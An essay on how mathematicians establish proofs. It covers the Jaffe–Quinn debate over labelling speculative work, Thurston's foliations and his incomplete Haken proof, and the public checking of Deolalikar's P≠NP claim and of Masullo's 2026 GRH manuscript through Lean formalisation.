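Jaffe and Quinn's article says the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed "after a generation of brilliant speculation". The school's history shows both the uses and the limits of labels. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes an 1889 paper in which Guido Castelnuovo, one of the school's leaders, relied on a principle he could not prove. He acknowledged this and wrote that science benefits "when we explicitly state what we admit and what we prove". Felix Klein proved the principle by topological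 methods in 1892, and Francesco Severi gave an algebraic proof in 1921.

Castelnuovo's collaborator Federigo Enriques was sometimes so sure of what he "saw" that he felt no need for a proof. When Fabio Conforto, a former student, said he couldn't see why a certain statement was true, Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto couldn't see the dog. De Toffoli and Fontanari think the school declined because its members could not share insights like this one. Jaffe and Quinn's labeling rule would hardly have helped, because Enriques didn't think he was speculating.

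### The proposed rules

Jaffe and Quinn described their rules as "truth in advertising". They were mostly existing customs for conjectures, which the article wanted people to apply more widely:

- Authors should say when their work is speculative and incomplete, and should leave a major share of the credit for the people who prove the result.
- In speculative work, they should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title and abstract should also contain a warning, so that people who see the paper cited will notice it.
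- Journals should not publish announcements of results unless they have already accepted the full papers. Anyone who cites unpublished work should say whether it is an announcement or a complete preprint.

If speculative papers were labeled as such, any mathematics journal could consider publishing them, and physicists could join the profession as theoretical mathematicians instead of being rejected as incompetent ordinary mathematicians.

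People who already chose their words carefully, as Ellingsrud and Strømme did, would have had to change little under the second rule. The ban on early announcements was more controversial, and Quinn himself had been an editor of the *Bulletin*'s research announcements. Morris Hirsch, a Berkeley mathematician, wanted to keep them because he learned from them about striking results in fields where he would never read the full proofs. He also understood that the editors required some written version of the proof. If they did this conscientiously, an announcement gave outsiders more protection than a rumour or a lecture.

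### Freedom, proof and credit

Atiyah agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but thought that Jaffe and Quinn's sanitised view of mathematics would condemn it to "an arthritic old age". New ideas are often dubious at first. Euler got good results from series that don't converge, and Ramanujan had remarkable insights without proofs. Mandelbrot worried that such rules might drive people away. He had worked for the probabilist Paul Lévy, whose colleagues complained that he never proved anything fully. Lévy was still not allowed to teach probability at 71, though others built on his intuitive results for years afterwards.

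Mac Lane had the opposite concern, that the proposal gave speculation too much status. "It is not mathematics until it is finally proved", he wrote. He was happy with conjectures, by which he meant specific proposed theorems from people who had made progress in the subject. He thought speculation was usually vaguer, and that a conjecture should lead to a proof and not to more speculation.

The rule about credit drew the best objections. Atiyah pointed out that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was essentially faulty. Better analysts corrected it, but mathematicians still gave Hodge the credit because his idea mattered more than the repair. The mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz added that in some fields a rigorous proof can be a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, while in others a careful student could supply it. No fixed division of the credit would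 be fair in both cases. Jaffe and Quinn's request that authors not claim all of it in advance was easier to defend.

Schwarz also thought the word "conjecture" covered too much. In 1987 he had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a tool for telling knots apart, could be derived from quantum field theory. A year later Witten gave a detailed heuristic argument for this, which led to hundreds of papers. Schwarz considered his own contribution negligible by comparison, yet under the proposed rules both men had merely made conjectures. He suggested labels from A to F. An A paper would contain a complete proof, an E paper would have gaps that its author expected to fill without any essentially new idea, and an F paper would give an argument that could not be made rigorous with the methods it used.

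René Thom, whose later work was among the article's cautionary tales, admitted that its account of him was fairly accurate. He called labels an excellent idea and proposed three of his own: a baby's cradle for living mathematics that people could still change, a tombstone for papers presented as eternally valid, and a temple for those approved by a "body of high priests". More seriously, he argued that rigour can only be "a local and sociological criterion", because it depends on what a paper's readers already know. This is a good reason to distrust claims of eternal validity, but readers in 1994 could still benefit from a label showing whether a paper met the standards of the time.

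### Who can tell what has been proved

Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed with Atiyah that suppressing speculation would be disastrous, but they did not see how labeling it as speculation would suppress it. They compared mathematics to a tree, in which only the leaves and a thin layer of wood are alive and the dead wood holds everything up. They placed speculation in the living part and said mathematicians should make sure that a result is sound before it becomes part of the dead wood. Their reply answers Atiyah's main complaint fairly well, since Euler could have published the same formulas under a more modest heading. It answers Mandelbrot less well, because editors would have had to enforce the rules against people like Lévy.

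They also said that most mathematicians who had contacted them were favourable, and that the editor had sought out other views. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe the reception as largely negative. That is true of the printed responses, but even Mandelbrot reported that the mathematicians he had asked tended to admire the article.

Almost everybody in the debate accepted that a proof differs from a plausible argument, but they disagreed about whether researchers could keep track of the difference informally. Friedan (1994), in *Response to Jaffe and Quinn*, asked whether mathematicians really had trouble judging for themselves how rigorous a paper was. Armand Borel, of the Institute for Advanced Study, thought mathematics would correct itself and had little need of "pundits who issue prescriptions". Both views are reasonable for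 people who know the experts in a field or can wait for them to settle what has been proved.

The historian Jeremy Gray was concerned about mathematicians away from the main research centres, who may rely on a claim unwisely because they don't know how far the experts discount it. In their reply, Jaffe and Quinn extended this concern to future generations, who can't ask those experts. They noted that few of their critics had been bothered by the problem themselves. Some mathematicians are good enough to separate the sound parts of new work from the rest, but most people have to rely on what has been published.

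Kolmogorov's theorem is a better example of this problem than of a dead area. According to Chierchia and Fascitiello, Yakov Sinai remembered that Kolmogorov gave a complete proof of it in lectures that began in Moscow in 1957. Mathematicians in the audience therefore had good reason to accept a result that readers abroad still doubted. His short 1954 paper did not appear in English until 1977.

Jaffe and Quinn accidentally provided another example. Their article lists the classification of finite simple groups, a proof estimated at 15,000 journal pages, among the successes that mathematicians had achieved. Mac Lane, who knew the field, mentioned in his response that a small part was still unpublished. Hirsch had heard that some parts had never been completed, and asked why nobody had made this public. An outsider who read only the article would not have known that the proof might be incomplete.

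The problem also affects results that experts have good reason to believe. Rittberg, Tanswell and Van Bendegem (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice in Mathematics*, discuss "ghost theorems", which specialists use in talks and proofs although nobody can find a proof in the literature. Sometimes the proof is too long and routine to be worth publishing. But newcomers without the specialists' knowledge may find it hard to take part, which Rittberg and colleagues argue can be an injustice.

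Quinn's later essay suggests why leading mathematicians might underestimate all this. Mathematics has about 5,000 subtopics, most with only a few researchers, who communicate with earlier and later researchers through published papers. The people who run journals and professional societies tend to come from large, active fields, where they can more easily ask a colleague. This is plausible, though Quinn gives no data on which fields the leaders come from.

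Explicit labels would have told outsiders more in most of these cases. They work best when authors know that they have no proof. For example, AI can increasingly guess the answers to even very complex mathematical questions without anything resembling a proof, and Klowden and Tao want standard procedures for citing these answers. But Gray pointed out that, as far as he knew, the authors in the cautionary tales had done their best to publish correct statements. An author may sincerely believe that a proof is complete, and the referee and other experts may agree.

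Symplectic geometry later had a dispute of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) reports that Dusa McDuff and Katrin Wehrheim published papers about problems in the field's foundations, including some in McDuff's own earlier work. They also questioned an important paper by Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono that had been available since 1996. Authors who think they have proved a theorem have no reason to call it a conjecture, so the 1993 rules could not have warned anyone. Outsiders can't learn from an author's label what other experts think of a proof, and they need to know that.

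## Thurston's foliations and his account of proof as shared understanding

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, was one of the mathematicians whose work Jaffe and Quinn criticised. He replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where he argued that mathematical knowledge exists more in people's minds than in documents. He drew on two episodes from his career. In the 1970s he published a series of proofs about foliations, and people stopped working on the subject. He then left much of his proof of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces unpublished, and that subject grew.

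### Striped fabric

A manifold is a space, such as the two-dimensional surface of a ball, that looks like ordinary flat space when one zooms in far enough on any point. Thurston described a foliation as a manifold made out of striped fabric, with infinitely thin stripes and no space between them. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, think this description conveys the meaning better than any formal definition. Mathematicians call the stripes leaves, and on a surface they are curves. In a three-dimensional space they can be surfaces, packed together like the pages of a closed book, but they can also curl up or wind around forever.

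The surface of a doughnut is easy to foliate because circles lying side by side can cover it. On the surface of a ball, circles of latitude work except at the poles, where they shrink to points, and every other pattern also fails somewhere. Euler's V − E + F reflects this difference, since it is 2 for the ball and 0 for the doughnut, as it was for Lhuilier's picture frame. The Euler characteristic extends this count to higher dimensions.

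A closed manifold, meaning one that is finite in extent and has no edge, can have a foliation with leaves one dimension lower than the manifold itself only if its Euler characteristic is zero. In 1976 Thurston proved the converse, that every closed manifold with Euler characteristic zero has a smooth foliation of this kind. Until then, people had mostly found examples one at a time. Georges Reeb described the first foliation of the three-dimensional sphere in 1948, and the topologist Dennis Sullivan recalls that the next new foliation of a sphere came in 1971.

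Thurston also proved a stronger result. Imagine a small flat card at every point of the manifold, with its tilt changing gradually from one point to the next. The cards usually don't fit together into leaves, but he showed that one can always tilt them gradually until they do.

### Why people left the field

Thurston assumed at first that other mathematicians wanted answers, and he proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other not to go into foliations because he was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and before long he moved on too.

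In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston denied that the subject had run out of questions. He blamed his papers, which drew on whatever mathematics he had picked up and assumed that readers shared his background. They also contained cryptic remarks, such as the claim that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He thought he had also misjudged what people wanted, which was to understand the subject for themselves and, since mathematicians get credit for theorems, to have some left to prove.

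Later work supports Thurston's view that the subject still had open questions. Meigniez's *Regularization and minimization of Haefliger structures of codimension one* (2009) gives a new proof of the 1976 result for manifolds of dimension four and above. Thurston had foliated the manifold except for some holes, extended the foliation into the holes, and used an advanced theorem by John Mather for the final adjustments. People came to believe that Mather's theorem was unavoidable, although Thurston had written only that this step "currently" seemed to need such background. Meigniez avoided it by using elementary methods and much of Thurston's own way of filling holes. In Meigniez's foliations, every leaf also passes arbitrarily close to every point of the manifold. This answered an old question and disproved a conjecture, more than thirty years after Thurston had supposedly finished the subject.

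Meigniez also remembers people in Paris telling him in the mid-1980s, when he was a doctoral student, that Thurston had killed the subject. He attributes the decline to this belief and to a feeling that the results were difficult, an explanation close to Thurston's.

The other French evidence is less clear. Orsay, near Paris, had a strong group working on foliations, and Laudenbach and Papadopoulos say that it eventually disappeared because Thurston had solved all the major open problems. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) similarly credits him with all the general existence results that people had hoped for. For comparison, contact geometry is closely related to foliations, and Thurston worked on it in the same years. He and H. E. Winkelnkemper proved one of its main theorems in less than a page, but the higher-dimensional cases remained hard, and the subject is still very active in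 France. This suggests that the shortage of famous open problems hurt foliations more than Thurston allowed, though clearer papers might have kept some people in the field.

Thurston left some of his arguments unpublished. In the early 1970s he found a proof about fields of two-dimensional planes, but he didn't write it up because he soon had a more general theorem. André Haefliger learned the proof from him and passed it on to Takashi Tsuboi, and *Thurston's h-principle for 2-dimensional Foliations of Codimension Greater than One* (2015) sets it out. The proof survived by word of mouth for about forty years, as Thurston's view of mathematical knowledge would suggest, but only because a few people remembered it.

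### Three-dimensional manifolds

Thurston next studied three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that every closed one can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. The most important is hyperbolic geometry, in which a line has many parallels through any point not on it. A few years later he proved this geometrization conjecture for Haken manifolds, which are roughly those that contain a surface along which one can usefully cut them.

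Few topologists knew any hyperbolic geometry, so Thurston concentrated on teaching the background. He sent out notes from his graduate course in instalments, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Many recipients ran seminars on the notes. A typical reader told him that they were inspiring and beautiful, but that the seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. He also held back proofs of results he could prove, so that others could get credit for them.

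French mathematicians remember the effects in much the same way. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, people at Orsay photocopied the notes, bound them chapter by chapter and left them in an office where visitors from all over France had to sign papers. Doctoral theses followed, and the students found jobs around the country and started their own seminars. An earlier Orsay seminar had shown how much written accounts left out. In 1976–77 its members worked through an outline of Thurston's theory of surfaces, got stuck on one problem and wrote to him for help. They found a complete answer only when he came to a meeting in the Swiss Alps in 1978.

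### The unpublished proof

Jaffe and Quinn used the theorem on Haken manifolds as one of their cautionary tales. Malkevitch's *Remembering Bill Thurston (1946-2012)* quotes their complaint that Thurston had given "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof. They said the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many investigators.

Thurston replied that he had a complete flow of ideas, including the details, and that it had withstood much scrutiny from himself and others. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem quickly, partly because of the available documents and partly because they trusted him and the experts he had explained it to. By 1993 he and others had published enough for most people to feel secure in citing it, and nobody in the field had asked him for details that were unavailable.

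Later research has complicated this answer. Thurston's proof involves cutting a manifold along surfaces until only balls remain, then constructing a hyperbolic geometry while gluing the pieces back together. At the last gluing, the geometries on the two sides of each surface must match. The skinning map, combined with the gluing, turns any choice of geometry on these surfaces into another, and the geometries match when this procedure leaves the choice unchanged. Thurston's "bounded image theorem" is the statement that, after enough repetitions of the procedure, the results all lie in a limited region, whatever the starting geometry.

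Thurston never published a proof of his bounded image theorem. *Windows, cores and skinning maps* (2016) reports that its authors knew of no proof. In *Thurston's Bounded image theorem* (2022), Lecuire and Ohshika gave the first complete proof, using techniques developed since Thurston's time.

Ohshika (2023), in *Thurston's broken windows only theorem revisited*, then found a counterexample to a statement that Thurston had apparently meant to use. Thurston had planned seven papers on the Haken theorem. He published one, and two more circulated as preprints. The false statement is the second of two parts of the third paper's main theorem. It fails for some manifolds built partly like a book, with several pieces attached around a common spine. Reordering the pieces can produce a different manifold with the same fundamental group, the algebraic record of its loops, and Thurston's statement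 didn't allow for this. Ohshika proved a weaker version that does, but it isn't strong enough to give the bounded image theorem.

The theorem about Haken manifolds is still true. Its proof needs only the weaker result that, from any one starting point, the repeated procedure keeps returning near some geometry, and others have proved this in detail. The theorem also follows from Grigori Perelman's proof of the full geometrization conjecture, as *From hyperbolic Dehn filling to surgeries in representation varieties* (2021) points out.

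Thurston was therefore right about the theorem, and the activity in France counts against the claim that he had blocked work on the subject. But Jaffe and Quinn were right that the written proof was incomplete, and this mattered more than Thurston admitted. John Morgan and Michael Kapovich each wrote an account of the proof, noting that they didn't know how to prove the bounded image theorem and using the weaker result instead. Experts therefore knew about the gap and how to avoid it, but someone who knew only that they accepted the theorem would not have learned that an important step in the original plan had no known proof.

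### Understanding instead of theorems

*On proof and progress in mathematics* begins by rejecting the question "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" Thurston thought it assumed that there is one settled theory and practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems. He asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He described somebody who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that they didn't want a list of answers. He believed that the controversy over the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem was also about understanding, since people had few doubts that the theorem was true but still wanted to know why.

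Thurston used the derivative to show that people can understand the same concept in many ways. For example, the derivative of f(x) = x² at x = 3 is 6. One can get this from the rule that the derivative of x² is 2x, or see it as the slope of the tangent to the graph. If x² is the distance in metres that something has travelled after x seconds, its speed after 3 seconds is 6 metres per second. It is also true that (3 + h)² is close to 9 + 6h when h is small, and that the curve near x = 3 looks like a straight line of slope 6 under a powerful microscope. Thurston listed seven such ways of thinking and then jumped to number 37, which involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". He commented that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

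The seven include the textbook definition. A function has derivative d at x if for every positive ε there is a positive δ such that the slope between x and x + Δx is within ε of d whenever 0 < |Δx| < δ. The essay mistakenly has a δ where the last ε should be. Taken literally, its version would allow the line y = x to have a derivative of 0 as well as 1, since one could choose δ = 2. A proof assistant would take the definition as written, but a reader who already knows what a derivative is will probably not notice the error, which illustrates Thurston's point.

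Thurston said that mathematicians in the same subfield, who share such ways of thinking, can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to one another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper. In conversation people draw, gesture and ask questions, so they can concentrate on whatever is unclear. A paper's author has to translate ideas into symbols, which readers then have to translate back.

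Outsiders take far longer because they don't yet have the ideas that the symbols are meant to evoke. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of his proof about Haken manifolds to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. Other parts were easy for the analysts and hard for the topologists. For some parts, nobody in the audience had the necessary background.

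### Where reliability comes from

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston was suspicious when people relied on results that had no known written source. But when he asked, they could explain the proof or send him to somebody who could. They also knew which published theorems were false. He concluded that written documents were "not really primary".

Thurston had written enough software to doubt that mathematicians' proofs were formally correct. He thought that getting a program to work at all required a standard of correctness perhaps a hundred times higher than the one for proofs, and that large programs still had bugs. He still believed mathematics was reliable, and he attributed this to critical thinking about the ideas rather than formal checking. He thought people were poor at checking every step but good at sensing where an argument might be weak. He did not want lower standards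 of proof. He welcomed work on formal proofs and expected proof software to become part of mathematicians' normal working environment, but in 1993 he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". Fermat's Last Theorem has since been proved in Lean.

Thurston also used Fermat's theorem as an example of experts judging a proof by its ideas. They had come to believe that Wiles's proof was basically correct long before anybody could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and that the experts had said only the details could settle the matter. They concluded that "the written documents really are primary". They also warned Thurston, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, against generalising from his own experience.

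Wiles and Taylor completed the proof in 1994, so the experts' first impression was right. But the earlier version had a real gap, and someone had to go through the details to find it. Thurston's account explains why experts are often right to be optimistic about a proof, but it is less helpful for deciding when a particular proof is finished.

### How to tell whether somebody understands

Thurston admitted that understanding is internal and hard to be fully aware of. It can also be an illusion. Enriques was sure that he "saw" his theorems, but his school made many errors. If understanding is only a feeling, it is a poor measure of progress, because a whole community can mistakenly feel that it understands.

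The philosopher and logician Avigad opens *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) with a quotation from Thurston's essay and proposes that understanding consists of abilities. To explain why we think a student understands complex analysis, we would probably describe the problems they can solve and the theorems they can apply. Understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step, but also to find the proof and others like it. This explains why mathematicians can check a proof line by line and still feel that they haven't fully understood it.

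Avigad compares two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1² and also 7² + 4². The first proof expands both sides of

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

and finds that they agree. This establishes the theorem but leaves it mysterious. The second uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, and defines the norm of a + bi as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows immediately. It also becomes clear where the two answers for 65 come from: (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 − i)(3 + 2i) = 8 + i.

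Somebody who has understood the second proof can do more than somebody who has only followed the first. They might guess that numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave in the same way, and prove it by replacing i with the square root of −2. A teacher can test for this ability by asking questions, which is clearly better than relying on the student's sense of having understood.

Many mathematicians in the 1980s could cite Thurston's theorem on foliations, but few could have changed its proof to get something new, as Meigniez later did. By the same test, the theorem was well established but the community's understanding of it was fairly thin.

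The abilities are still hard to measure. Avigad accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and depends on context, since we expect different abilities from a student and an expert. No list of abilities is complete, and any test samples only some of them. Having the abilities doesn't guarantee that a particular statement is correct. Thurston would have passed almost any test on three-dimensional manifolds, but he still wrote a false theorem about them.

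Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has the abilities, which could belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. An AI system that could adapt a proof to new problems would therefore understand it to that extent. Thurston, however, asked about human understanding. If only the AI system could adapt the proof, mathematicians could cite another theorem but would, by his measure, have made little progress.

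## Two claimed proofs examined in public, in 2010 and 2026

Thurston thought that mathematicians were poor at checking every step of a proof but good at sensing where it might be weak. Large groups have twice tried to find the weak points in a claimed proof of one of the most famous conjectures, working in public and within days. In August 2010 they examined Vinay Deolalikar's argument that P ≠ NP, and in November 2026 they examined Alessandro Masullo's argument for the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Neither argument survived in its original form. Lipton and De Millo, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on social processes, were each involved in one of these cases. Lipton hosted much of the first discussion on his blog, and De Millo wrote about the second.

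### A week in August 2010

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer within such a bound. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are not.

Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, emailed a manuscript of about 100 pages to a small group of experts on 6 August. Stephen Cook, who had posed the problem in 1971, commented that it appeared to be a "relatively serious claim", and the manuscript was on the web within two days. Lipton discussed it on 8 August on his blog, *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then at MIT, doubted the proof before studying it in detail. He promised to add $200,000 of his own to the Clay Mathematics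 Institute's $1 million prize if Deolalikar won it.

On 9 August Lipton published a first list of possible problems. His posts attracted hundreds of comments, including some from leading complexity theorists and from the Fields Medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao. There were soon too many for anybody to follow, so participants collected the drafts, objections and some background reading on the existing wiki of Polymath, a project for solving mathematical problems collectively. Lipton posted a reply from Deolalikar on 11 August. The next day he published a post titled "Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?", which contained a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on the kind of logic Deolalikar had used.

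Tao suggested dividing the question into three. The first was whether the argument proved P ≠ NP after minor changes, and he thought the answer so far was no. The second was whether it did so after major changes, and he thought the answer so far was probably no, unless somebody added substantial new ideas. The third was whether the general strategy could ever separate two classes of problems, which he considered still open and worth discussing.

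Deolalikar then took the drafts off his website. He said he had fixed all the issues in a longer version, which he had sent to a few researchers and would submit to a journal. No journal has published it.

### Deolalikar's argument and Immerman's letter

Deolalikar's proof concerned k-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with k variables, and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. If k is at least 3, a fast method for k-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Showing that k-SAT has no fast method would prove that P ≠ NP.

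Deolalikar used a discovery from statistical physics. As one adds random clauses to a formula, its solutions split into an enormous number of clusters that are far apart, shortly before the clauses become impossible to satisfy. Within a cluster, many variables have the same value in every solution. He argued that describing such a set of solutions takes exponentially many numbers, while anything a fast algorithm can produce has a much shorter description.

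Giving the probability of every possible setting of 100 true-or-false variables normally takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers. If each variable depends only on the one before it, a short description of 199 numbers is enough: one for the first variable and two for each of the other 99.

To show that fast algorithms always lead to short descriptions, Deolalikar turned to finite model theory, which studies what logical formulas can express about finite structures. Immerman and Moshe Vardi had each proved in the 1980s that the properties in P are exactly those expressible in first-order logic with an added "fixed-point" operation, provided the structure's elements are ordered. First-order logic allows statements about all elements or about some element. The fixed-point operation builds a relation in stages. For example, to find which pairs of towns are connected by road, it starts with the pairs that a single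 road joins, then adds the pairs that two roads connect, and continues until there are no more pairs to add.

First-order formulas are local, meaning roughly that whether one holds for an element depends only on its near neighbours. Deolalikar wanted to use this locality at every stage. But an ordering relates every element to every other, which makes them all neighbours and locality useless. He therefore replaced the ordering with a successor relation, which links each element only to the next one, and the theorem still holds. He claimed that the stages would not depend on the order in any case.

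Immerman replied that they can. The fixed-point operation can rebuild the whole ordering from the successor relation: x comes before y if y is the successor of x, or the successor of something that x comes before. After enough stages, every element is again related to every other. The successor relation is enough for the theorem because the ordering can be rebuilt this way, so Deolalikar could not keep the theorem and rule out the rebuilding.

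Immerman's other objection was that Deolalikar had considered only fixed points that build up a set of single elements, and had assumed that this restriction lost no generality. An ordering, however, is a set of pairs. One can encode each pair as a new single element, but that element must be linked to both members of the pair, which puts distant elements two steps apart and again destroys locality. At best, the argument applied to a weaker logic that cannot express everything in P.

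### A proof that would make an easy problem hard

Other critics asked whether the same reasoning would apply to a problem known to be easy, instead of examining the logic itself. In XORSAT, each clause specifies whether the number of true variables in some group is odd or even. Solutions to random XORSAT clauses also fall into many distant clusters, with variables that keep the same value throughout a cluster. But one can solve the clauses quickly by adding them together to eliminate variables, as in school algebra. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, and exactly one of y and z is true. Adding the two clauses cancels y and shows that x and z are equal. One addition is therefore enough to find the two solutions, "false, true, false" and "true, false, true", even though they differ in every variable.

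If clusters of this kind proved that k-SAT was hard, they would apparently prove the same about XORSAT, which is not hard. So Deolalikar had to point to a step that worked for k-SAT and failed for XORSAT, and his critics could not find one in the manuscript. Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist, had a more general worry. The arrangement of solutions is a feature of one list of clauses, but only the problem as a whole can be hard, because a program could have the answer to any single list built in.

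Seminar audiences often ask the same kind of question, and they can do so without reading all 100 pages. But such a question can show only that there is a mistake somewhere, and an author can always hope to repair it. In his letter, Immerman identified the steps that failed, which required knowing the underlying theorem extremely well. The two objections were more persuasive together than alone, because the XORSAT problem made it unlikely that a small change to the logic would rescue the proof.

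### Masullo's manuscript

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians define by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. The generalized Riemann hypothesis, or GRH, is the same claim about related functions called L-functions, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ….

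On 20 November 2026, hours after a mathematician at Anthropic released an AI-assisted proof of GRH, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford geometer and president of the American Mathematical Society, published Masullo's manuscript, *The Music of the Primes*, on his teaching blog. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the work was "all human, with no AI", and "so far looking good". Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading the manuscript closely for months. He and Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it and show it to enough people before announcing it. Vakil now asked people to check it quickly, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

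Masullo described the manuscript similarly. According to the Chinese news report *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026), he wrote that he had started the work 12 years earlier and that the draft contained all the main ideas. He added that he and Conrad knew of scattered omissions, and that he had wanted another year to fix them.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), published about 13 hours after Vakil's post, gives the most detailed public description of the argument from those first days. Masullo started from an explicit formula due to André Weil, which has a sum over primes on one side and a sum over zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes had turned it into a trace formula, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo wanted to extend this to all primes. He split a large mathematical object into pieces, prime by prime, and claimed that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing,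 which would leave the case Connes had already worked out.

In the unusual last step, Masullo measured distances between functions so coarsely that only zeros in a strip around the line of real part 1/2 would show up in the formula. The strip could be as narrow as one liked, so no zeros would remain off the line. He concluded that the Riemann hypothesis is "a topological phenomenon".

### What readers found within hours

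Some early comments were about presentation. About three hours after the release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon who has worked extensively on the material in the last appendix, said that the appendix's hundred or so pages were mostly standard and could be much shorter.

Others had more serious complaints. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, quotes an update that Vakil added after about eight hours, saying that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Vakil thanked them and wrote that all doubts would have to be resolved to the community's satisfaction before anyone could accept the proof, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *Claude宣称攻克黎曼猜想数小时后，斯坦福数学家公布纯人类证明* (2026) adds that he declined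 to vouch for the strategy.

APPSO lists some of the gaps. The section meant to recombine the pieces for the different primes contains only a title and a footnote, "Include section." The theorem that the remaining primes contribute nothing refers to a quantity v without specifying which v. The chapter that derives GRH from the trace formula is two pages long, and one of its theorems reads, in full, "Let F be a number field", with the correct statement promised in a footnote. The next chapter cites a theorem from this one that Masullo never stated. Seventeen references are also broken and appear as "??".

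Anyone can notice a footnote that says "Include section" without AI, but it is harder to tell which of the missing parts matter in a 940-page manuscript. A reader on the forum LessWrong, who went through it with AI tools, found the first six chapters mostly complete and thought the trace formula for individual primes might be a real contribution. However, the step from individual primes to all primes was missing, and it was nearly equivalent to GRH itself.

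The difficulty is to be expected there because the zeros that the hypothesis is about appear only when all the primes are taken together. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. A product of finitely many of these factors is not zero for any s. An author can therefore do a lot of correct work on one prime at a time without starting to prove the hypothesis.

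### Ninety people and their agents

凤凰网科技's *黎曼猜想迎来罕见一幕* (2026) reports that by 22 November a team was already trying to rewrite Masullo's argument in Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), an essay last updated on 30 November, describes a public project in which about ninety people and their coding agents formalized the manuscript. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole claim rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

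A reader can conclude little from the number 293 alone. A statement can be false as printed because its author forgot to exclude zero, as in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and take a few seconds to repair. Lean cannot infer what an author meant, so formalization turns up many such slips, and a long draft by a careful mathematician could easily contain dozens. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote that he had received several AI "analyses" of the manuscript by 23 November. He did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix.

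The finding about the equivalent step is much more important. A proof that assumes something equivalent to its conclusion does not establish that conclusion, even if every other line is correct. The step may still be true. GRH has a Lean proof for the L-functions that the AI-assisted work covers, so anything equivalent to GRH for those functions is also true. But Masullo had no independent argument for the step. As with Givental's proof, a correct result did not make the argument for it complete.

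The manuscript remains an unfinished draft. In *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (Number 10, 2026), De Millo reports that Conrad described it as "undergoing major revision" before experts could judge whether the method worked. Conrad said the AI announcement had left two unpalatable options, releasing an unfinished paper or letting an AI company claim the historical credit first. Calegari thought Masullo would deserve praise if he could finish a different argument on his own, or if his ideas led others to a new proof.

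De Millo contrasts this slow reading with the AI-assisted proof, which Lean certified almost at once. He argues that real peer review questions the ideas in a proof instead of "rubber-stamping an exit code". This fairly describes what Conrad was doing. But the public project made the clearest progress on Masullo's manuscript by writing it out in Lean, and used the result to find the missing idea, so mechanical checking and criticism were parts of the same work. The project also had an advantage over Conrad, who was helping a former student improve a draft and presumably gave him the benefit of the doubt on sections still to come, which strangers had no reason to do.

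### Speed, expertise and courtesy

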